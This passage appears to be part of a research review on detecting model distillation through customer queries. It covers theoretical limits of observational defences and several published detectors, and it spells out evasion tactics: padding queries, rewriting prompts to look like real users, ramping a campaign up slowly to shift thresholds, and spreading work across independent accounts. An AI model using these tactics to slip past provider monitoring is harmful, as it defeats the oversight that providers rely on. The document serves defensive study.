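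Khilar's experiments used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations with about a million user messages from 98,331 internet addresses. The messages span 56 weeks, or roughly 18,000 a week. If every message counted, these users would exhaust a shared budget of 1,000 in less than ten hours. If only maths messages counted, about 1.5 percent of the total, the budget would last less than four weeks. After that, the chatbot would have to refuse everyone's maths questions, even if nobody had been distilling it.

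Even a budget of 800,000 maths answers would run out in less than six days if customers sent ten million requests a day with the same share of maths. A database auditor could keep giving out answers that followed from earlier ones, since they revealed nothing new. A language model provider has no comparable test, because whether another worked solution improves a student model depends on that model.

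The alternative is to limit how many answers each account can receive. If the limit is b, a distiller who needs N answers must open N/b accounts. With a limit of 1,000, it takes 800 accounts to collect 800,000 answers. Reducing the limit to 100 raises this to 8,000 accounts but also cuts off every honest customer with more than 100 questions. If the limits renew each month, the distiller can use fewer accounts and wait.

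Anthropic has reported distillation on this scale, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spread evenly over that many accounts, 800,000 answers would come to about 33 each. A student revising for an exam could easily ask that many questions in a week, so any limit low enough to stop the distiller would also make the service useless to the student.

Separate budgets thus protect a skill only if opening accounts costs more than the answers are worth. If each account costs $10 to open and allows 1,000 answers, a campaign to collect 800,000 answers needs 800 accounts, which cost $8,000. At 2,500 tokens each, the answers cost about $80,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price. The accounts therefore add about 10% to the cost of the answers, too little to deter a distiller willing to pay for them.

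A provider could also pool only the accounts that seem to be working together, so that a campaign's accounts share one budget and honest customers keep their own. The provider would then have to work out which accounts belong together, and if it couldn't link them through payments or network addresses, it would have to rely on their queries alone.

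## Is there a proof that watching queries cannot be enough?

An observational defence assesses clients using only the queries they send. It can compare every query from every account, but it doesn't use information about who pays or where the connection comes from. Researchers have proved several limits on what such a defence can achieve. Some apply to any auditor and any kind of query, but the best-known theorem covers only small, simple models.

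### When ordinary queries are enough

The simplest limit on auditing queries applies if someone can copy a model using only the kinds of query that ordinary customers send, in the usual proportions. Each query could then have come from an honest customer, and the whole set looks like a sample of normal traffic. A defence that refuses the copier on this evidence must refuse honest customers just as often.

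Someone can copy a logistic regression model using only queries that look ordinary. If the model scores loan applications, for example, real applications work as well as invented ones, as long as each adds information the others don't. Counting queries doesn't help either, because the copier needs so few.

An observational defence can therefore work only if the copier needs specially chosen queries rather than ordinary ones. Learning theorists study this difference by comparing random examples (randomly drawn inputs with their correct answers) to queries that the learner chooses.

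Parity functions show how large the difference can be. A parity function adds up the input bits at a secret list of positions and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. If the secret positions are the first and third, the input 1011 gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the function returns 0, while 1100 gives 1 + 0 = 1, so it returns 1.

If every answer is correct, a learner can find the secret from roughly n random examples, where n is the number of input bits, because each example is a linear equation. But if a random tenth of the answers are wrong, the equations contradict one another, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover the secret from random examples. The assumption that no efficient way exists is called learning parity with noise, or LPN. Cryptographers trust it enough to have built public-key encryption on it.

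Lecture notes from MIT (2026) show that a learner who can choose queries learns much more easily. The learner asks about a random input, then about the same input with one bit changed. The two correct answers differ exactly when that bit's position is in the secret list. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the comparison is wrong 18 percent of the time, so a majority vote over a few dozen such pairs is almost always right. The learner repeats this for each position.

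An auditor could easily catch this learner, because long random inputs almost never differ in exactly one bit.

### Queries that look random and still teach

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) ask whether a learner could choose useful queries without leaving such a pattern. They imagine a biologist who wants to be the only one to learn anything from her experiments, even though her colleagues can watch all of them. A drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test compounds has a similar problem, because the laboratory could sell the results to a competitor. Canetti and Karchmer point out that the same mathematics applies to a customer who copies a model while its provider watches.

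The definition has two parts. The learner must, with high probability, end up with a function almost as accurate as the best one of the kind it is looking for. The record of its queries and answers must also look random, meaning that a simulator with only random examples can produce a record that no efficient program can distinguish from the real one.

Simulatable auditing used a simulator to show that refusals reveal nothing new to the user. Covert learning instead protects the user, with a simulator that shows the queries reveal nothing new to the auditor. This guarantee holds even if the auditor has other information about the function, which matters because a provider already knows its own model and only wants to find out whether someone is copying it.

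The learner hides each useful query by adding a mask to it. For a parity function, the answer to the sum of two inputs is the sum of their answers, where inputs are added bit by bit and 1 + 1 counts as 0. A learner who knows the answer for the mask can therefore subtract it from the answer to the masked query and get the answer to the useful one. The mask can't just be an earlier random query, because an auditor could subtract that query and recover the useful one.

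Canetti and Karchmer build the mask from a secret combination of many earlier random queries and then flip some of its bits at random. An auditor who could distinguish the masked queries from random ones could also break LPN. The flipped bits cause errors in the learner's results, which the learner can overcome by combining many answers.

They proved that this works for noisy parity functions and, with more effort, for small decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether an applicant owns a home, and each answer determines the next question. "Small" means the tree's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input variables. According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), no one knows whether such trees can be learned efficiently from uniformly random examples. Efficient methods that use chosen queries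 have existed for decades.

Canetti and Karchmer also considered an observer who can alter the answers. Their learner already has some examples it knows to be correct and mixes them into its queries as tests. Since the observer can't tell the tests from the other queries, it can't falsify enough answers to spoil the result without a high risk of falsifying the answer to a test, which the learner would detect. A provider that secretly gives worse answers to suspected copiers runs a similar risk, because a customer can include questions whose answers it already knows.

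### Karchmer's theorem

Before this work, researchers mostly judged detectors by testing them against known attacks. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), for instance, describes a detector for decision trees that checks how a client's past queries fall around the tree's decision boundaries. It raised no false alarms on simulated honest clients and hindered an existing tree-stealing attack, though the paper calls the defence only a first step. Testing against a known attack can't show how a detector would perform against a new one.

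Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, calls a defence complete if ordinary clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from copying the model. He showed that, for models that small decision trees can represent, no efficient observational defence can be sound if it meets even a basic form of completeness. A defence is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result assumes a strong form of LPN, in which even algorithms considerably slower than efficient ones cannot solve the LPN problem.

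A complete defence must accept a client whose queries are an ordinary random sample. If it rejected a covert learner, which masks its queries, much more often than that client, it could efficiently distinguish masked queries from random ones, and anyone could use it to break LPN. So if LPN is hard, the defence must accept both at nearly the same rate, and the covert learner can copy the model.

Keeping the detector's design secret doesn't stop the attack, because the copier doesn't need to know anything about the detector. The copier also doesn't adjust later queries in response to earlier answers, so the auditor has no signs of adaptation to look for. Even linking all colluding accounts perfectly wouldn't stop the attack, because the copier can send every query from a single account.

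A learner can also hide by dividing its queries among several servers. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) presents a method that limits what the servers can learn about the function being learned, even if all but one of them pool their records. This result is less directly relevant to model stealing because a provider already knows its own function, but providers have a similar weakness when customers reach a model through several cloud platforms.

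### When a defence could be secure

Karchmer's framework also gives conditions under which efficient copying is provably impossible. Suppose a defence admits only clients whose queries resemble an ordinary random sample. An attacker who gets past it can then learn no more than they could from random examples, so they can't efficiently copy a model that is hard to learn that way.

The provider's model has to belong to a class whose typical member is hard to learn, which is called average-case hardness. Worst-case hardness would not be enough, because the hard cases might be rare and the provider's model might not be one of them.

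This positive result depends on a complete and sound defence, and his main theorem rules out an efficient one for small decision trees. Other kinds of model may have such a defence, but someone would have to find it and prove that the model is hard to learn.

The hardness condition is also hard to meet for models produced by machine learning. If a company trained its model on ordinary labelled examples, then a learner with enough ordinary examples can produce a similar model, because the company did. Copying may still be too expensive, since training can take a vast number of examples, but Karchmer's proof requires a stronger barrier than cost.

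### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for language models

Canetti and Karchmer's attack targets small decision trees and assumes that every input is equally likely. Neither condition holds for a large language model, whose customers don't send random bits. Karchmer extended part of the attack to inputs whose features are independent but not equally common, but that version works only for models that depend on very few features, something like ten for a model with 1,000.

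The words in a sentence depend on each other, so flipping random bits in a prompt would produce nonsense that even the simplest filter could detect. To extend the theorem to language models, someone would have to design masked queries that read like real customers' prompts and whose free-text answers could still be decoded. No such method exists. Anand, Caro and colleagues write in *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) that there has been little progress on new covert learning algorithms, even for simpler problems. They suggest that the reasons may be the need for hardness assumptions and the strictness of the definition.

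The theorem also leaves largely open how many queries an attack needs. The number of queries in an efficient attack might grow with the cube of the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs that would be a billion queries, which a provider would notice from the volume alone.

None of this makes language models safe, because covert learning matters only where ordinary queries are not enough. As Anand and colleagues note, a learner who can succeed with random examples does not need to hide its queries, because it can send random ones. Distillers are often close to that position. Khilar found that when a student model already had some skill at maths, natural-looking prompts improved its score as much as prompts from a maths data set did. The simple case at the start of this argument then applies, and it involves no cryptography.

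A student that lacks the skill needs many more answers on that subject. If ordinary customers rarely ask about it, the distiller has to depart from the usual mix of questions to get those answers. How far it can depart before an auditor notices is a statistical question.

### Ordinary customers who behave like a campaign

Khilar gives four propositions on this question, each applying a standard statistical argument to query streams. They hold even if the auditor has unlimited computing power, and they apply to natural text as well as to bits. They concern distillation campaigns spread over many accounts that the provider can't link by other means.

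Benign coordination, the degree to which ordinary users in a group resemble one another, makes extraction campaigns hard to detect. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework on the same evening, and a company may send one template from several accounts. An auditor who looks for unusually similar accounts will find such groups every week, and can detect a campaign only if its accounts are more alike than the accounts in those groups.

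The first proposition covers a benign group whose queries follow exactly the same probabilities as the campaign's. Let π be the share of weeks in which such a group appears, independently of everyone else's traffic. Let α be the false-alarm rate, here the share of innocent weeks in which the detector raises an alarm. The share of campaign weeks that any detector can catch is then at most

α/π

A week with the benign group looks exactly like a week with the campaign, so the detector raises an alarm equally often in both. If it catches the campaign in 90 percent of weeks, it also flags 90 percent of the weeks with the benign group. When π is 10 percent, the benign group alone causes false alarms in 9 percent of innocent weeks. An auditor who tolerates false alarms in only 1 percent of innocent weeks can therefore catch the campaign in at most 10 percent of weeks.

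If the benign group appears every other week, the limit falls to 2 percent. If it appears in fewer than one week in a hundred, the limit exceeds 100 percent and doesn't restrict the detector. The strength of the result therefore depends on how closely campaigns resemble real users, which nobody has measured on a commercial provider's logs. The resemblance would be closest in a campaign that forwards real users' requests through a relay.

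Benign groups make a campaign harder to detect even if none of them matches it exactly. Suppose the detector gives each group a score for how distinctive it is, and a typical week has ν benign groups with independent scores. To keep false alarms to a share α of weeks, the auditor must set the threshold so high that only about α/ν of benign groups exceed it. If α is 1 percent, a campaign has to outscore 99 percent of benign groups to be flagged when there is one such group a week, and 99.99 percent when there are a hundred.

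Detection should therefore be harder for larger providers, other things being equal. But Khilar's data did not follow the formula closely. For one detector, the threshold hardly changed as the number of users grew, so the assumption of independent scores was wrong there. Khilar treats this proposition only as a guide to the direction of the effect.

Hooda and colleagues (2023) found a comparable trade-off in detectors that look for near-identical images, like the one Debenedetti and colleagues exploited. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, they derived upper limits on the detection rate of a general class of such detectors and related those limits to the false-alarm rate.

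### How long detection takes

A campaign that differs only slightly from ordinary traffic may pass unnoticed in any one week, but the evidence builds up. Khilar's third proposition says how quickly. If weekly scores are independent and the campaign continues unchanged, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α)/D weeks

Here α is the probability of ever raising a false alarm, not the rate per week. D is the relative entropy between campaign weeks and innocent weeks, which measures how much evidence an average campaign week provides. If the two kinds of week have identical probability distributions, D is zero and the campaign stays hidden forever.

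Suppose a weekly detector fires in 20 percent of campaign weeks and 1 percent of innocent ones. D is then about 0.43. With α at 1 percent, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so the auditor needs about 11 weeks. If the distiller disguises the campaign and halves the detection rate to 10 percent, D falls to 0.14 and the auditor needs about 32 weeks.

This is better for the provider than never detecting the distiller, but the distiller keeps collecting answers in the meantime. At 1,640 queries a week, the rate in most of Khilar's experiments, it collects about 18,000 answers in 11 weeks and more than 52,000 in 32 weeks. Even 18,000 is well above the 10,000 answers that produced the SmolLM2 student's largest gain.

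The formula also assumes that the auditor knows how likely each score is with and without a campaign. A practical test has to estimate these probabilities from past weeks, which limits how much evidence any single week can provide. With the history available to Khilar, even an obvious campaign took about three weeks to confirm at the 1 percent level.

### The square-root law

The fourth proposition describes the campaign that is hardest to detect. The distiller starts from real users' prompts and changes only their proportions, sending slightly more of the useful ones and slightly fewer of the rest. This works better than disguising prompts from a maths data set as chat messages. Within each category, the distiller's prompts are statistically identical to those of ordinary users, so the only evidence is the slightly higher share of useful ones.

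Let p be the share of ordinary queries that are useful to the distiller, and c the share in its own traffic. Each query then provides, on average, this much evidence:

c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

When c is close to p, this is approximately (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). The evidence depends on the square of the difference, so a small departure from the usual mix is almost free. Over n queries, the number of useful ones beyond what ordinary users would have sent is m = n(c − p), and the total evidence comes to about m²/(2p(1 − p)n). The auditor needs ln(1/α) for an alarm, so the distiller can stay below that level as long as m is no more than about

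√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

In the public chat logs that Khilar used, p was 1.48 percent for maths. Twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week make 19,680 queries. With an α of 1 percent, the result is √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605), or about 51.

Ordinary users sending that many queries would ask about 291 maths questions, so with 51 extra the distiller asks around 342. That raises the weekly count from about 24 to 28, which is hard to notice in any single week because the count varies by about five by chance. If the distiller asks many more than 51 extra questions, an ideal auditor can expect to detect it within the twelve weeks.

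This is a severe limit for maths. To collect 1,000 maths answers without changing the mix at all, a distiller would have to send about 68,000 queries. Sending more helps only slowly, since a hundred times as many queries allow only ten times as many extra ones. But the result depends heavily on how popular the skill is. The same formula gives very different totals for other values of p, again over 19,680 queries:

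| Share of ordinary queries that are useful | Useful queries in the ordinary mix | Extra ones allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 13 |
| 1.48% | 291 | 51 |
| 10% | 1,968 | 128 |
| 30% | 5,904 | 195 |

If 30 percent of customers' requests are about code, a distiller who wants coding answers can collect nearly 6,000 without changing the mix, so the extra 195 hardly matter. Observational defences are therefore weakest for the skills customers use most, which are likely to be among those a competitor most wants.

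The calculation also favours the auditor by assuming that they know which accounts to watch and the exact value of p. In reality the share of maths questions changes with the school year, and an increase from 1.48 to 1.74 percent could have many innocent causes.

If the auditor doesn't know which accounts to watch, the distiller can make each of its accounts imitate a particular type of customer, such as one who asks mainly about maths. The evidence is then the number of such customers. Khilar's formula for how many accounts can hide in this way is

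√(2Aq ln(1/α)/(w(1 − q)))

where A is the number of accounts, q is the share of them that belong to the imitated type, and w is the number of weeks. In the chat logs q was 0.25 percent for maths. A service with 100,000 accounts would then have about 250 genuine maths users, and about 14 distillers' accounts could hide among them for twelve weeks. If the type made up 10 percent of customers, about 92 could hide. These accounts may send nothing but useful queries, as long as they send them at the rate and in the manner of real users of that type.

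A campaign with thousands of accounts would far exceed both figures, so an ideal auditor should notice it. In practice, though, an auditor has to learn what is normal from past traffic, which varies from week to week and may already contain other campaigns.

### What these results leave open

Neither Karchmer's theorem nor the square-root law covers evidence outside the queries. A covert learner's queries look random, but the learner still has to pay for them and connect from somewhere. Prompts are much easier to fake than identities. A distiller can rewrite a million prompts automatically, but each new account may need its own payment card, phone number and connection.

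The argument behind α/π extends to such records, since it holds for whatever the auditor observes. Payments, addresses and working hours help only if their probabilities differ between a campaign and a benign group, which seems likely for at least some of them. A company that tests a product from ten accounts will usually pay for all ten openly and can explain what it is doing, while a distiller has to make its accounts look unrelated. Timing may also differ, for example if supposedly separate customers all pause at the same moment, although Khilar did not test this.

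A provider can also intervene rather than only watch. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the periods are random, the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on what ordinary traffic looks like, so a distiller can't distort it by gradually changing that traffic. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. But it took twelve weeks, and it also flagged legitimate teams whose software switches accounts automatically, in 82 to 98 percent of cases.

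Limits on the answers, like OpenAI's and Google's changes to their interfaces, don't require the provider to tell customers apart. *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical study of model stealing, concludes that a provider can distort its answers enough to hinder copying while keeping service quality high.

The reasoning trace is the most obvious part of an answer to withhold to hinder distillation. In *The Distillation Game*, a small student model learned far more from traces than from final answers on grade-school maths problems, but the advantage was much smaller on harder ones. Withholding traces also prevents honest customers from using them to check the model's work.

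## How well do detectors work in published experiments?

Researchers have built detectors and measured how well they work, first on image classifiers and more recently on chatbot traffic.

### Watching one account

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, presented what they believed was the first general technique for detecting model stealing. They tested it on image classifiers, including one that reads handwritten digits. Many attackers at the time started with a few real images and altered them by fixed amounts to learn where a classifier's answers changed.

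PRADA measures the distance from each new image a client sends to the closest earlier image that the classifier put in the same class. Among ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Altered images lie at distances the attacker chose, so they produce spikes in the distribution. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates a statistic called W, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. It raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

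On the digit classifier, PRADA caught one attack after 120 queries, another after 130, and a third, which begins with random images, after 5,560. It raised no false alarms in any 50-query block from the simulated innocent clients.

Detection worked less well for a classifier of traffic signs. The threshold that caught every attack also raised many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car, whose images resemble one another because it photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

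PRADA analyzes each client's queries separately, so an attacker with many accounts can defeat it. An attack of 1,600 queries spread over 20 accounts puts only 80 on each, too few for the test to start. Even with longer histories, PRADA would miss much of the pattern because it never compares an altured image with its original when they come from different accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. PRADA did make attacks from a single account harder, because the attacker would have needed at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one to keep the distances looking normal.

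PRADA also depends on the attacker using artificial images. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, simulated an attack using natural images from an unrelated collection. PRADA barely reacted, even at a mixing ratio of 30 percent.

The original procedure did no better on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6 percent of innocent query streams and 49.0 percent of attackers' streams, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two.

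### Testing a window of traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector tests whether a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, has the same mix of content as past ordinary traffic. The provider doesn't need examples of attacks to set it up.

A small language model first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A function k then scores the similarity of any two embeddings, from nearly 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. The detector compares a batch of ordinary queries, X, with the new window, Y, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

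MMD² = average similarity within X + average similarity within Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

For m queries in X and n in Y, this is:

MMD²(X, Y) = Σ k(xi, xj) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yi, yj) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xi, yj) / (mn)

The first two sums leave out the comparison of each query with itself. If X and Y have the same mix of content, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. For example, if all three are 0.30, MMD² is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If the new window contains a large block of medical questions, the average similarity might rise to 0.40 among its own queries and fall to 0.25 between them and ordinary traffic. MMD² is then 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.20.

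The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing pairs of ordinary batches 1,000 times and taking the value that 95 percent of the results fell below. Only 0.3 percent of innocent windows raised an alarm, rather than the expected 5 percent or so, because the detector averages 20 comparisons for each new window, which makes the score steadier. With a single comparison, the rate was 5.3 percent.

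The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. It caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries were attacks. It caught 93.7 percent of windows when attacks made up 10 percent of the queries (150 queries), and 59 percent when they made up 5 percent. A rival method based on each query's distance from ordinary traffic caught 70.5 percent at the 5 percent share, but it also flagged 14.2 percent of windows that contained only ordinary queries.

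The detector works much better on larger windows. In a subset of five pairings with a 5 percent attack share, it caught 74.4 percent of 1,500-query windows but only 1.2 percent of 100-query windows. The test is therefore unlikely to flag a single account with a hundred queries, so a provider would have to pool queries from several accounts.

Liu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who chooses queries that resemble ordinary traffic. In one pairing, this reduced detection at the 5 percent share from 84 to 70 percent. At shares of 10 percent or more, the detector still caught every window. Choosing such queries also made the copied model worse at judging whether film reviews were positive. Its accuracy fell from 76.4 to 67.4 percent, where guessing would score about 50.

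These results depend on a clean record of ordinary traffic. When attack queries made up 5 percent of the reference data, the detector flagged 62.7 percent of innocent windows but only 0.3 percent of windows with a 5 percent attack share, because the contaminated reference had the same mix of queries as the attacked windows.

### Why real weeks raised more false alarms

In each pairing that Liu and colleagues tested, the ordinary queries came from a single source, such as film reviews, news articles or medical questions. The windows with only ordinary queries were random samples from the same collection as the reference, so the two differed only by chance. A provider has to compare this week's queries with those from earlier weeks, and people's questions change over time.

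Khilar ran a version of the same test on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. He compared each week with the four before it and set the threshold from the previous eight weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1 percent of innocent windows. The actual rate was 11.6 percent. Topics had drifted, and the number of active users, which also affects the score, had changed.

The test could still distinguish many campaigns from ordinary traffic. When Khilar calculated afterwards the threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of exactly 1 percent in the test weeks, the test caught 58 percent of campaigns that sent problems from a public maths collection. A provider can't choose a threshold this way, because it must set one before it sees the week's traffic.

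### Looking for accounts that deviate together

Khilar's own detectors look for a group of accounts whose queries differ from ordinary traffic in the same way. He developed them on the earlier part of WildChat, and repeatedly adjusting them on the same weeks could have inflated their results. He therefore fixed every setting and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that he had not used for any design choice.

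In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones. Each sent as many queries as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640 a week, an average of 33 per account. Detectors that judged one account at a time had caught at most 1 percent of such campaigns in the earlier weeks.

The new detectors first summarise the topics of each account's queries and measure how they differ from the previous four weeks of traffic. The simplest version then looks for a group of accounts with large, similar deviations. A campaign can weaken this signal by mixing ordinary prompts into every account's queries (padding). Suppose an account's maths questions make it deviate by 4 on one topic scale and 1 on another. If ordinary prompts replace half its queries, the deviations shrink to about 2 and 0.5, and an innocent user with a strong interest in chemistry may stand out more.

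Padding doesn't change the direction of the deviation, however. Khilar's most robust detector therefore ignores its size. If ya and yb are the lists of deviations for two accounts, after removing the week's average, the detector calculates

similarity(a, b) = (ya · yb) / (|ya| |yb|)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |ya| is the length of the list ya when drawn as an arrow. Deviations of (4, 1) and (2, 0.5) have a similarity of 1 because they point the same way. The detector calculates this similarity for every pair of accounts, finds the strongest shared pattern, and selects the accounts that contribute most to it.

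The detector then scores the selected group, giving a high score if the queries concentrate on a broad topic without containing many near-duplicates, which are common in ordinary groups. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99 percent of those from past weeks. Another version scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

The table shows how often each version raised an alarm in one-week windows of 64 to 252 accounts. An alarm counted as a detection only if there was no alarm in the same window without the added accounts.

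| Contents of the window | Size and direction | Direction only | Direction only, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users only (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain maths campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaign with half its queries padded | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts with extra maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Ten accounts running a maths benchmark | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Three accounts running a maths benchmark | 88% | 34% | 93% |

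All three versions caught most plain campaigns, but only the direction-only detector caught padded ones. It caught 50 to 57 percent of them in repeated tests on these windows, 89 percent with a different embedding model, and 96 percent when each window held all of a week's active users. The version that scores 20 groups missed padded campaigns because the highest of its 20 scores is often large even in a week without a campaign, which raises its threshold.

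False alarms occurred in close to 2 percent of windows instead of the intended 1 percent, which seems tolerable. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 weeks and windows from the same week are not independent.

Benign coordination also changed over time. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern among real users with the strongest one left after shuffling their queries between accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the earlier weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks. If a provider measured benign coordination only once, the measurement would soon be out of date.

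### The price of hiding

Evading a detector is worthwhile only if the answers still improve the distiller's model. Khilar tested whether they did by training a small student model, SmolLM2, on 3,000 answers from each type of campaign. Before this training, SmolLM2 solved almost none of the maths problems.

The plain campaign raised the student's score by 10.4 percentage points, and the half-padded one raised it by 7.6. Real users' prompts with extra maths evaded every detector but raised the score by only 2.2 points. The most effective campaign that evaded every detector used maths problems that another model had rewritten to sound like real users' prompts. It raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42 percent of the plain campaign's gain.

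This result is encouraging for providers, but I would not assume the 42 percent applies to a real distiller. The 4.4 points amount to only about 18 more correct answers. The model that rewrote the problems had just 1.5 billion parameters, and a classifier accepted only 395 of its 5,000 attempts as user-like. A stronger model might produce convincing prompts far more often, so the distiller would lose less by hiding. The earlier elicitation experiments also suggested that a student that already has most of the skill loses little or nothing by hiding. Khilar did not simulate relays, which already have real users' requests and don't need to imitate them.

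The detectors typically caught the plain campaign in its first week, but by then the distiller had collected about 1,640 answers, enough to raise the student's score by 8.8 points.

### Slow starts, small shares and benchmark runs

The most serious failure occurred when a campaign slowly increased its traffic over the eight weeks before the test. The direction-only detector's success rate fell from 98 to 32 percent, and the rate for the version that scores up to 20 groups fell from 89 percent to zero.

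This happens because the threshold sits at the 99th percentile of past scores, so a campaign needs to contaminate only slightly more than 1 percent of past windows to push it up. After that, the detector treats the campaign's own scores as normal. Khilar suggests keeping an old, fixed set of reference data alongside the recent one. In the earlier weeks, this raised one detector's success rate against slow campaigns from 12 to 44 percent, but with false alarms in 5.2 percent of windows.

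The second weakness is that colluders made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in Khilar's main tests, far more than a large provider would face. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, he found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near 1 percent.

Khilar built populations of up to 10,000 accounts by combining users from different weeks. When he gave the simplest detector the 50 colluding accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size, so the signal was still present. When the detector had to find the group itself, it selected other accounts. Scoring up to 20 groups largely solved this for plain campaigns, but only with thresholds chosen after seeing the results. The best threshold he could set in advance gave false alarms in 5 percent of windows.

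Dividing a large provider's customers into small windows doesn't help, because it separates the colluders as well. In 352 tests with one colluder per window, every detector failed.

The benchmark results in the table suggest that better thresholds won't enable the detectors to tell distillation from legitimate testing. A company that runs a standard maths test from ten accounts sends the same kind of traffic as a distiller collecting maths answers, and the detectors flagged both equally often. They also flagged human-written maths questions more often than machine-generated ones. The detectors pick up unusual concentration on a topic, whatever the reason, so somebody still has to find out what the flagged accounts are for.

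### What timing adds

When one of Khilar's early detectors raised an alarm, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. Closing the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign running, so a provider also needs a way to find the others, including those whose prompts look ordinary.

In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tried to identify dispatchers using only the times when requests start and answers finish. Campaign software often has fewer workers (parallel processes that send requests) than accounts. If eight workers share 40 accounts and each waits for an answer before continuing, at most eight accounts are busy at once. When one account goes quiet, another soon becomes active, which wouldn't happen with 40 independent users.

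The following ratio measures the effect:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for the separate accounts

Independent accounts give a ratio of 1. If each worker is busy for a share p of the time and picks one of M accounts at random for each request, the ratio is

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

With 40 accounts and workers that are busy 80 percent of the time, R is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2, so the total varies about a fifth as much as it would if the accounts were independent.

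To find the rest of a campaign, Khilar starts with a seed, a few accounts that another alarm has already identified. He ranks all other accounts by how well their timing fits one of three patterns: being busy when the seed is idle, starting a request just after a seed account's answer ends, or being busy at the same moments as the seed. To choose a pattern, he hides one seed account at a time and checks which pattern ranks it highest.

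He measured the rankings by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 20 percent of the accounts as a seed, the AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 within 20 minutes, for four common ways of sharing work between accounts. That test used 742 accounts on a live system with simulated users. He also added simulated campaigns to real logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each hour. The AUC in that test was between 0.94 and 1.00.

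A ranking with a high AUC can still have many mistakes near the top. In an earlier test with 703 accounts, Khilar selected as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, and only 72 percent of those selected belonged to the campaign. The method also worked less well for some kinds of software. When workers kept using an account until the provider refused it or a time limit expired, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.81. When each worker used one account for a whole task, the ranking was no better than chance.

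A legitimate company can produce the same timing pattern. Khilar included a company that spread a queue of jobs over ten accounts. The method ranked its accounts perfectly, and his classifier gave the company the same label as a campaign that assigned requests at random. Timing can show that accounts share software, but not what their owner does with the answers.

The Chutes logs contained real examples. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would typically have made the counts vary by about 14 either side of the average, so a program was almost certainly rotating requests among the accounts. Khilar couldn't tell who ran it, and sharing accounts this way may be legitimate on such a platform.

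Searching without a seed was much less successful. It missed the simulated campaign in all three hours of Chutes logs, although it did find the group of 46 real accounts. Campaigns can also avoid leaving a timing pattern by making their accounts work independently. This barely slows them if the provider's rate limits are loose. With strict limits and few workers, the best such campaign kept only 55 to 61 percent of its normal speed.

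### Testing suspects with random changes

Both studies also propose active tests, in which the provider makes a random change to a suspected group's service and watches how other accounts react. For example, the random slowdown described in the last section tests whether the group's work moves to other accounts.

A coin toss for each of 12 weeks decides whether the provider slows the group, which gives 4,096 possible schedules. Khilar excludes the two in which the provider slows the group every week or never, leaving 4,094. If the other accounts are unrelated to the suspects, each schedule is equally likely to be the best match for the rises and falls in their activity, so the probability that the real schedule matches best by chance is 1 in 4,094.

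In simulations with innocent accounts, the test gave one false positive in 120 runs at the 1 percent level. A campaign that didn't move its work escaped detection but lost 40 percent of its speed. Khilar estimates that at a threshold a provider could realistically use, the test would also slow about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected.

The timing study replaces the weekly slowdown with a 150-millisecond delay. For each request, the provider secretly tosses a coin and, on heads, holds back the end of the answer by that amount. If the same worker then sends its next request from another account, that request will also start late. The provider compares when requests arrive after heads and after tails, then reshuffles the coin results thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

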